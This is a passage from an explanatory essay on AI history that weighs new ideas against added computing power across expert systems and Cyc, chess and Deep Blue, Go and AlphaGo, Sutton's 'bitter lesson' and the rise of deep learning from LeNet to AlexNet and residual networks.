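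Yet early evidence suggested a way round this problem. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. A plant pathologist supplied one set, and a program derived the other from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new cases the expert's rules put the right disease first about 72 per cent of the time, and the derived rules about 98 per cent. The expert had chosen the features that the program examined, so his knowledge contributed to both results. Still, a computer working from examples could do better than an expert at writing the rules, the part of the job that people found hardest.

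XCON and MYCIN could not learn from their mistakes. They repeated an error until someone edited a rule, so every improvement took human labour, and the work of keeping them correct grew with their size.

MYCIN's treatment of uncertainty had a flaw that more rules would have made worse. Suppose two rules each support a diagnosis with strength 0.6. The program combines them to give 0.84, which is reasonable if they draw on separate evidence. But if both respond to the same laboratory result in slightly different words, the answer should stay at 0.6. Such overlaps become more common as the rule base grows. Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, set out in his 1988 book, dealt with this by representing explicitly which pieces of evidence depend on which, and then applying ordinary probability theory. This was a conceptual advance by the definition used here, because adding rules could not have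 removed the double counting.

### Where the business failed

Some causes of the collapse had little to do with what rules can express. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at about a billion dollars in 1985 alone. Some of that money went to companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which sold "shells", inference engines with an empty knowledge base. Customers still had to fill the knowledge base, which accounted for nearly all the cost. They wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their industry, and none of the four best-known companies exists today.

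A system could also work and still save very little. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. If it took a tenth of the working day, a perfect diagnostic program could free at most a tenth of the doctor's time. In large firms, where many employees handle parts of the same transaction, an expert system was of little use until someone connected it to the company's database, and many systems were not connected.

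The collapse of the Lisp machine business was the most visible event but the least informative about AI. Most researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, so Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and Texas Instruments sold workstations designed for it. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had a much larger market, improved faster and cost less. Builders moved their rules onto these cheaper machines and onto personal computers, which made expert systems easier to run, and the Lisp machine makers, the companies most closely associated with expert systems, lost their customers.

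Rule-based methods remained in use, though less conspicuously. Database companies built rule processing into their products, and NASA's rule language CLIPS, an indirect descendant of the one used for R1, brought the method to ordinary computers. Senator thinks an AI technique that is first seen as the next breakthrough usually becomes one component among others.

He draws parallels between the expert systems boom and large language models, including inflated claims, specialised hardware and failing pilot projects. He mentions an estimate that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He says a boom can end in disillusionment, as the expert systems boom did. It can also deflate slowly towards realistic use, or end in what he calls explosion, where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He hopes for the slow deflation and does not rule out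 the explosion.

But two of the differences he notes bear directly on why the earlier boom ended. A language model comes with knowledge learned from text, while an expert system shell came with none. And today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world, whereas Lisp machines sold in small volumes and lost out to a bigger market. Because Senator sets aside whether language models can reason or reach general intelligence, his comparison is a better guide to investment and research funding than to technical limits.

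### Cyc and the plan to write down common sense

If expert systems failed because they lacked knowledge outside their own subjects, the obvious remedy was to add more. Douglas Lenat spent almost forty years trying to do so. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium that American companies formed in response to the Fifth Generation.

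Lenat's reasons came partly from two of his own programs. AM, from the mid-1970s, explored mathematics by modifying concepts and keeping the interesting ones. It started with simple ideas about sets and reached prime numbers, but then stopped producing good ideas. Its successor, EURISKO, could also modify its own rules of thumb, and it designed a fleet with which Lenat won a national war-game tournament in 1981. Eventually it stopped producing good ideas too. Lenat concluded that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has, so one that starts with very little soon stops learning.

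He also attributed brittleness to a lack of common sense. One of his examples was a program that approves a loan to a teenager who claims to have held the same job for twenty years. Any adult would see the problem, because nobody can have worked for longer than they have been alive. Builders of loan programs don't write such things down, and neither do encyclopedia writers, who assume that readers know them. On this view, a computer can't pick up common sense by reading, because it needs common sense in order to read, so people would have to supply some first.

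In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He and Feigenbaum described three stages. First, people would enter knowledge by hand. In the mid-1990s, they expected, the system would have enough knowledge to learn faster by reading, with people answering its questions. Eventually it would reach the limits of what people had written and make discoveries by experiment. The forecast was unusually good in that it gave an amount, a date and a visible sign of success.

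Cyc's builders did change some of their method. They dropped numerical certainty factors, partly because a 0.90 from one person and a 0.91 from another were not comparable, and had the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion instead. They divided the knowledge into contexts, so that vampires could exist in a context about fiction but not in the one about everyday life. They also added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules because a general logical search was far too slow.

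The combinatorial explosion gets worse as knowledge grows, because doubling the number of relevant rules at each step multiplies the number of possible six-step chains by 64. Adding knowledge therefore requires more computation unless the system has some way to ignore most of it, which the contexts and special modules were meant to provide.

### What came of it

Lenat reported in a 1995 article that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years and held around a million hand-written statements. That was four times as many as his first plan required, but Cyc had not reached the threshold. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million, after well over 1,000 person-years. This was about a hundred times the original estimate, but that ratio overstates his error because many of the statements were simple facts rather than the kind of rules he had counted in 1986. Still, by any count, Cyc received far more knowledge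 than Lenat had said it needed. Software helped draft some later entries, but Cyc never took over its own education by reading.

Outsiders had few chances to test how useful Cyc's knowledge was. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited in 1994 with a long list of common-sense questions, and Cyc could handle very few of those he managed to try. A more formal test followed ten years later in Project Halo, which Paul Allen's company Vulcan paid for. Three teams, one from Lenat's company Cycorp, encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook at a cost of about $10,000 a page, and their programs then answered new exam questions. All three earned roughly a modest pass. Cycorp's system had by far the most general knowledge but did not come first.

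Chemistry examinations may have been a poor test of the benefits of common sense. Cyc also found paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers find suitable patients in its records. But such work needs specialists to add knowledge for each application, much as earlier expert systems did. Lenat had promised that a broad base of knowledge would make these additions progressively easier, but Cycorp published little that would let anyone check this.

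Critics explain the outcome in different ways. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it needed an endless supply of hand-entered facts and could not develop on its own. Drew McDermott, who had chaired the 1984 panel, gave up on a related programme in 1987. He had come to think that very little everyday reasoning is deduction, so researchers cannot write down the facts first and decide later how a program will use them. Hubert Dreyfus held that common sense consists largely of skills that people acquire by having bodies and living among others, and that a list of facts about chairs does not amount to knowing how to sit in one.

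If Domingos is right, a machine that collected its own facts could succeed where Cyc failed. McDermott's argument would still apply to such a machine if it could only make deductions from those facts. If Dreyfus is right, a machine could not get common sense from text alone, however it used the text. Language models now answer many ordinary questions about objects and people after learning mainly from text. This counts against the strongest reading of Dreyfus and fits Domingos's view.

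Lenat believed that Cyc still had a role alongside language models. In July 2023, a few weeks before his death, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its reasoning, keeping track of what different people believe, and withdrawing a conclusion when new facts undermine it. They argued that language models were fluent and broad but unreliable, while Cyc could show every step from its premises to its answer. They proposed joining the two, so that Cyc would check a model's claims and give it true statements to learn from, and the model would draft new entries for Cyc.

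Their case for explicit reasoning is stronger than their case for Cyc. A chain of valid steps can be inspected, as MYCIN's could, and a doctor or judge may have good reason to insist on that. But they based their case for Cyc on descriptions of its abilities and examples they had chosen, and did not compare it with a language model on questions picked by outsiders. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained that too little was public to judge how well Cyc worked.

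### One version of the paradigm

Cyc refutes Lenat's forecast that a few hundred thousand rules, or a few million, would let a system take over by reading. It is also strong evidence against the broader hope that common sense has a threshold that a team of ordinary size can reach by hand. It is harder to say whether a much larger team could have reached it. At the average rate up to 2017, ten times as many statements would take about 9,000 more person-years, or 900 people working for ten years. Governments have paid for larger projects. But no published curve showed how Cyc's performance on a fixed set of new questions changed as the knowledge base grew, so nobody could tell whether Cyc was a tenth of the way to the goal or had stopped getting closer.

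Common-sense facts, such as that water is wet and that parents are older than their children, do not change, so the people who encode them at least avoid the upkeep that DEC faced. An expert system for a changing product needs continual revision. Adding rules to XCON therefore permanently increased its upkeep, and only a cheaper way of producing and revising them could have changed the economics.

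Symbolic AI includes more than rules typed in by people. Its rules can come from data, as Michalski and Chilausky's did, and its search can exploit the structure of a problem, as later logic solvers do. A language model might also write rules that a logical system then tests. Cyc's record is little evidence against these combinations, because they change the source of the knowledge, but it is no particular evidence for them either. Someone would still need to show, on problems that a hybrid's builders did not choose, that the explicit rules improve the answers enough to justify the work of keeping them consistent.

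## When was more computing power enough?

Chess programmers faced much the same choice as the builders of expert systems. They could write down more of what good players know, or they could let the computer look at more positions. They could test which helped fairly easily, since two versions of a program can play each other hundreds of times and each game has a clear result.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

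Until 2017, nearly every strong chess program relied on minimax search. Such a program follows possible moves and replies to some depth, counted in half-moves (one turn by one player). It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up values for the pieces, king safety and other features. Higher scores are better for the program. It then works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and its opponent will pick the lowest.

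Suppose the program has to choose between moves A and B:

1. A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and +1. The opponent would choose the second, so A is worth +1.
2. The first reply to B that the program examines leads to a position worth −2. The opponent can therefore hold the program to −2, or perhaps to something worse.
3. B is already worse than A, so the program skips the other replies to B.

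Skipping replies in this way is called alpha-beta pruning, and it always finds a move as good as the one a full search would find. With 35 moves available at each turn, a search four half-moves deep has about 1.5 million final positions. A program that always happens to look at the best move first needs to score only 2,449 of them.

John McCarthy, one of several people who invented the method, pointed out that human players prune like this too, yet Alan Turing and Claude Shannon missed it when they planned their chess programs. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes his remark that people are not very good at identifying their own rules of thumb. So chess did need an idea, but programmers had it by about 1960. Mac Hack Six, which Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues wrote at MIT in the 1960s, also had good rules for ordering moves and a table of positions it had already scored, according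 to *Computer Chess and Search*. The best programs of the next thirty years were recognisably similar.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much searching deeper improved his chess machine, Belle, by having copies play each other at different search depths. Each additional half-move added roughly 200 rating points, enough for the deeper searcher to score 76 per cent. With ideal pruning, each additional half-move requires about six times as much computing, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves and the square root of 35 is close to six. Later experiments found smaller gains at greater depths, and games between near-identical programs may exaggerate the gain against people.

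### A thousand times faster than Belle

Feng-hsiung Hsu began building chess machines as a student at Carnegie Mellon University and later moved to IBM. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster, which comes very close to testing the effect of more computing power with the method unchanged.

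Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and was rated around 2250, master level. Searching a thousand times faster adds about four half-moves of depth, which on Thompson's trend gives a rating of about 3050. Deep Blue, which came out of Hsu's work, examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Given Kasparov's rating of about 2800, that score corresponds to a performance of about 2850. This is some 200 points below the trend, though six games are too few to settle the exact figure. Still, anyone who extended the trend in 1983 would have correctly expected a machine of Deep Blue's speed to challenge for the title.

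Other things changed besides speed. Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and grandmasters helped the team adjust it and prepare openings. The 480 custom chips took over three years to design. Together they could have examined about a billion positions a second, but the actual rate was lower because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors, since what one processor may skip depends on what another has already found.

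Some of these improvements can be roughly measured in rating points. From 1991 to 1995, while Hsu worked on the new chip, his colleagues Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane raised the previous machine from average grandmaster strength to a rating of about 2600, a gain of perhaps 100 points. Kasparov beat the first version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, IBM roughly doubled the speed and added about 1,600 features to the evaluation function, some of them in response to problems in the 1996 games. The two results differ by about 180 rating points, of which about 80 would come from the added speed if Thompson's trend held. Two six-game matches are far too few to make that estimate reliable, but knowledge and engineering clearly mattered.

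Even so, scale was enough by the definition used here. Deep Blue's team refined a method from the 1960s and ran it with far more computing power, and nobody had to discover how grandmasters think. Better ideas later made such speed unnecessary. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary computer, searching about 8 million positions a second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed. Those ideas would have let a computer beat the world champion sooner, but Deep Blue did it without them.

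### What Hofstadter expected

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1996, after it won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

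This may sound like moving the goalposts, but I think that description would be unfair to Hofstadter.

After Deep Blue's victory, he had to either accept that the machine had general intelligence or give up the claim that championship chess requires it. Deep Blue could only play chess, so calling it generally intelligent would have been absurd.

Early AI researchers had also linked chess to general intelligence, but they concluded that chess was a good route to it, whereas Hofstadter concluded that a champion program was far away. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 account in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the pioneers expected the secret of great chess to reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that someone should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. The pioneers were right that a machine would win,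 though it took forty years rather than the ten Simon had predicted, but almost nothing from the victory carried over to other subjects. McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

Other sceptics got their dates wrong. Kasparov said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000, but Hsu's Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year. The Scottish master David Levy, who was more careful, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won.

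### Why the recipe failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess. With ideal pruning, searching one half-move further ahead multiplies the work by about 16, the square root of 250, so a thousand times the computing power extends the search by only 2.5 half-moves.

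Evaluation was an even bigger problem. A chess program can get a useful first estimate of who is winning by adding up the values of the pieces. But in Go all stones are alike, and whether a group of them will survive can depend on a fight lasting dozens of moves. Nobody wrote a formula that judged such positions well, so searching deeper mostly led to more positions that the program could not assess. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a 29-stone head start and still won.

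The year before, the astrophysicist Piet Hut had told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. A computer did so nineteen years after his forecast. He had good reason to think that the method used for chess would fail at Go, but he also assumed that nobody would find another method.

The first part of the new recipe was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom and others developed in 2006. Instead of applying a formula to a position, the program plays quick, partly random games from it to the end and counts the wins. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

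1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves through the tree of positions it has built so far.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays a quick game from there to the end.
4. It records the result at every position along the way.

In a common version, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

win rate + c√(ln N / n)

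where n is the number of games tried with that move, N is the number tried from that position with any move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1, and the program has won 48 of 80 games with move A and 10 of 20 with move B. A gets 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, and B gets 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries B next, even though A has done better so far, because it knows less about B. If B continues to win only half its games, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to A.

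Go programs could now turn computing power into strength. In 2008, a program running on a supercomputer beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in 2013 another won with a four-stone handicap. But running more simulated games only averages out random error. If the simulations regularly misplay a certain kind of fight, running more of them only makes the wrong estimate more precise until the search tree grows deep enough to cover the fight.

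### Taking AlphaGo apart

The London company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which added two deep neural networks to this search. The policy network suggests promising moves. It learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and it predicted their moves correctly 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then improved a version of this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, learned from games that the improved version played against itself. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

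That year, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported how well the program played with parts of it removed. In the table, "quick games" are the Monte Carlo games, and a gap of 200 points again means a score of 76 per cent for the stronger player.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Search with quick games, neither network | 1457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no quick games | 2177 |
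| Search with policy network and quick games | 2416 |
| Search with both networks and quick games | 2890 |
| The same, on more than twenty times the hardware | 3140 |

Adding both networks to the search added more than 1,400 points, and adding the search and the value network to the policy network added almost as much. Using more than twenty times as many processors added 250. How much a part added depended on which other parts were present. The value network added 620 points to a search without a policy network, but only 474 to a search with one. The table covers only the hardware that AlphaGo used while playing. Training the networks took about a month on 50 graphics processors, which nobody could have bought in 1997.

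AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against an earlier opponent than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. It needed fewer because its networks selected and evaluated positions better.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random play, and one network replaced the two used in earlier versions. For each move, the network guided a search of 1,600 steps, which usually found a better move than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results and to predict the winner, and the improved network guided the next games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

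DeepMind also measured separately some of the causes of AlphaGo Zero's strength. A newer network design added about 600 rating points, and combining the two networks added about another 600. When a copy of the network was trained on human games, it predicted human moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network was playing better within a day. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5185, and its network reached 3055 without search.

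The winning program ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee. But its training used a great deal of computation, with 4.9 million games and 1,600 search steps per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is about 1.6 trillion steps. Success at Go therefore required a conceptual advance, and the new methods required more computing power than earlier researchers had.

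The same approach then improved on brute force in chess. Hans Berliner, who had tried to build chess programs that played in a human style, wrote after Simon's death in 2001 that he doubted anyone would try again. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero, had played 1,000 games against the leading program, Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

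### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from these games in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount, so they build in their own knowledge of the subject. This helps at first and satisfies them, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computation for search and learning. Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision.

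"The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods to look for, though people often take it to mean that AI needs only bigger computers. Sutton wants researchers to build "meta-methods" that can discover things for themselves, and he writes that success came when computation became available and someone found a way to use it well. Monte Carlo tree search was a new method that fits his lesson.

Sutton's examples support his argument to different degrees. Deep Blue beat the programs that tried to imitate human thinking, but the 8,000 features it used to evaluate positions were human knowledge too. Sutton writes that the efforts to use human knowledge in Go proved "irrelevant, or worse". AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for that because it learned without human games, but the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned from them.

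The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Sutton was wrong. Networks that recognise images work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Training a network to learn this would take many times more computation. People also choose the network's design, prepare the training data and label the examples, so Brooks thinks the human work has moved rather than disappeared. He mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red, and he thinks teaching the network this through labelled examples would take as much human effort as building it in.

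He also objected to the resources that more computing required. Computer chips were improving more slowly, only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He concluded from the seventy years of AI research that researchers should count all the resources a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

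Sutton and Brooks disagree less than they seem to. Sutton does not deny that designing a learning method takes ingenuity. He opposes building in what the method could learn by itself. Building in a network's ability to recognise an object anywhere in a picture is a borderline case, which he accepts in current vision systems. Brooks's point about cost is harder for Sutton to answer, because a method that will outperform others in twenty years may be useless to someone who needs a working robot now.

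### Sutton on language models

Many people have cited Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with him in the interview *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but said that they also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and lost.

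Patel asked why such a system couldn't start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that people could have started with human knowledge in every case of the bitter lesson, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because they became locked into it. He pointed out that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge.

That example is weaker outside games. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games at almost no risk, and the rules determined exactly who had won. A system that learned medicine from random trial and error would have neither advantage. And "always" is too strong even for Go, because the program that first learned from people had already beaten Lee.

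Sutton has since credited some systems that combine the two approaches. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he counts AlphaGo and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, among the systems capable of true discovery. In his view, these systems can all test their own attempts, such as by running a program or finishing a game. He still thinks that language models cover only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and in 2026 he co-founded a company to develop agents that never stop learning.

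Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was an empirical observation about seventy years of history and need not apply to the next seventy.

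## Was deep learning a new idea or an old one with more computing power?

Sutton counts computer vision among the cases that support his bitter lesson, and the networks that took over that field in 2012 closely resembled ones from the 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of about 1,000 units on 7,291 small images of digits from handwritten postcodes. Training its 9,760 weights took three days on a workstation, according to Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), and the network then read about 19 out of 20 new digits correctly. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so once it had learned to detect a stroke in one place, it could detect that stroke anywhere.

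Progress then stalled, because networks with many layers trained badly. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that by 2008 many researchers had moved to methods such as support vector machines, which look for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin on either side. A computer can reliably find the single best solution to a support vector machine's training problem, a guarantee that backpropagation did not offer. Communications of the ACM reports that many people had doubted since the 1980s that a network with random connections in several layers could work out the right answers from data.

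### Ten layers and a factor of a million

The doubters had a good technical reason. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the correction signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's curve. For the S-shaped curve of 1986, the slope is σ(1 − σ), where σ is the unit's output, and it peaks at only 0.25, when σ is 0.5. If the weights are about 1, ten layers shrink the signal to at most 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about one millionth. The first layers therefore hardly change while the last ones learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991.

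Larger weights help only up to a point. A weight of 4 would cancel the slope of 0.25, but large weights also tend to produce large totals, which push units onto the flat parts of the curve. At a total of 4, the slope is 0.018, so even with a weight of 4 the signal shrinks to 7 per cent in a single layer. If the weight times the slope is 2, the signal grows a thousandfold over ten layers and training becomes unstable.

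Faster computers do little to solve this problem. If learning slows in proportion to the signal, each extra layer makes the first layer learn four times more slowly, so a computer 1,000 times faster makes up for only five more layers.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Four researchers in Lugano asked whether deep networks really failed under ordinary backpropagation or only needed more training time. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained five plain networks, without convolution, on a standard collection of 60,000 digits. They used a graphics card, a part designed for video games, which did the training about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. A separate set of 10,000 digits gave these error rates:

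| Hidden layers | Weights | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best network got 35 digits wrong. The previous records, both from more complicated methods, were 39 and 40 errors. The complications were therefore unnecessary, though the difference is too small to show that plain networks were better. Training that network on an ordinary 2010 processor would have taken about six months. Processors were at least 20 times slower in the 1990s, when researchers first tried plain networks on these digits, so training it then would have taken about ten years.

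Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. But their method differed slightly from the one used in 1986. Their program rotated, stretched and bent every digit slightly before each pass through the data, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They also used an activation function with a maximum slope of 1.14 instead of 0.25.

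With that curve, the correction signal could pass through nine layers without shrinking much. A unit connected to 1,000 units in the next layer receives 1,000 correction signals, some positive and some negative, which largely cancel. Their sum is typically √1000, or about 32, times as large as one of them. The starting weights lay between −0.05 and 0.05, with a typical size of 0.029, and 32 × 0.029 is about 0.91. Multiplying by the curve's slope gives a factor of at most 1.04 per layer. With the 1986 curve and the same weights, the factor would have been at most 0.23, and the first of nine hidden layers would have received a signal more than 100,000 times weaker than the last.

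Also in 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio turned this balance into a general rule for choosing the starting weights. If each unit has n inputs, weights of about 1/√n keep the signals at roughly the same size. For 1,000 inputs that is 0.032, close to what the Lugano group used. Choosing the weights this way adds no computing time.

### ImageNet and the contest of 2012

Recognizing photographs required far more examples than recognizing digits, which are small and simple. Fei-Fei Li's team, then at Princeton University, began building ImageNet to supply them. Friends and colleagues doubted the project, and the team was hardly thinking about neural networks. Earlier collections had held tens of thousands of labelled images, while ImageNet grew to about 15 million in some 22,000 categories. The team took the pictures from the web and paid people online to label them.

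From 2010, an annual contest used 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. Its main measure was the top-5 error, the share of new images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won in 2012 with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the second-best entry, which combined several classifiers based on hand-designed image features.

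The winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, still eight points lower than the rival's.

AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that training AlexNet took about 6.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, which two graphics cards completed in five to six days. A good workstation in 1989 performed roughly a million operations a second, so the same training would have taken it about 20,000 years.

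The people who built deep networks mostly credit data and computing power for their success. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and his co-authors say that deep networks disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more of both. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, call AlexNet "basically just" a convolutional network of the kind LeCun had been developing for years, with a few novelties. LeCun and Hinton had defended neural networks for decades and had an interest in saying they had been right. But Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, also wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that the general idea was not new and that computing power and data had helped make it practical.

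### What the new parts of AlexNet added

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several of their new features by training networks with and without them. The errors given here are top-1 errors, meaning that the program's best guess was wrong.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear units instead of S-shaped ones | Training six times faster in a small test network |
| Two graphics cards and a larger network | Error 1.7 points lower |
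| Normalising the outputs of neighbouring units | Error 1.4 points lower |
| Varying the colours of the training images | Error over 1 point lower |
| Overlapping the regions that some layers summarise | Error 0.4 points lower |
| Removing one of the middle layers | Error about 2 points higher |

A rectified linear unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever the total is positive, so the slope no longer shrinks the correction signal. Without a sixfold gain in speed, AlexNet's training run of five or six days would have taken about a month. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grows 100 to 1,000 times a decade, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes two and a half to four years. If speed was all that the new units provided, a few more years of hardware improvement would have provided the same benefit. The units may have provided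 more in deeper networks than in the small one where the sixfold gain was measured.

Dropout is harder to assess. It switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Without it, AlexNet overfitted substantially, learning peculiarities of its training images that did not help with new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no error rate for a network without dropout, so their results don't show how much of the eight-point lead would have remained. A larger set of labelled images would also have reduced overfitting, but it would have cost far more than dropout, which only doubled the number of training steps.

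The other measured gains are too small to explain an eight-point lead. The layer-removal experiment shows that depth mattered more than the number of weights, because each convolutional layer held less than 1 per cent of the total.

### Why 34 layers did worse than 18

Researchers tried still deeper networks. By 2015, carefully chosen starting weights and layers that rescale signals during training had largely solved the vanishing gradient problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that deeper networks needed more than this. They trained networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, with and without "shortcut" connections, and measured the top-1 error.

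| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Network with shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network did worse even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting was not the cause. It could have matched the 18-layer network exactly if its layers had copied the trained 18-layer network and the 16 extra layers had passed on their input unchanged, but training did not find a solution that good. Three times as much training did not fix the problem, and the correction signals had not vanished.

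A shortcut carries the input of a pair of layers past them and adds it to their output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the two layers compute from it, the pair passes on

y = F(x) + x

When the best output is x unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. Plain layers would have to learn to reproduce x, which is surprisingly hard. The shortcuts in the table added no weights and almost no computation.

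With shortcuts, He and colleagues trained a 152-layer network that needed less computation per image than a successful 19-layer network of the previous year. A combination of such networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent, about a quarter lower than the best earlier result of 4.82 per cent. On a smaller collection of images, shortcuts reduced the error of a 110-layer network from more than 60 per cent to 6.43 per cent. A 1,202-layer network trained on the same collection fitted its training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than the 110-layer network with shortcuts, probably because 50,000 images were too few for its size.

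Kaiming He and colleagues could not explain why deep plain networks train so badly. They suspected that training slows exponentially as layers are added. If so, shortcuts were a conceptual advance by the definition used here, because no feasible amount of computing could have replaced them.

### The hardware lottery

Neural networks also benefited from the market for video game graphics cards. Drawing a game and training a network both require doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Until 2007, researchers who wanted to use a graphics card had to rewrite their calculations as drawing operations. That year the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its cards, and Cireşan's group relied on it.

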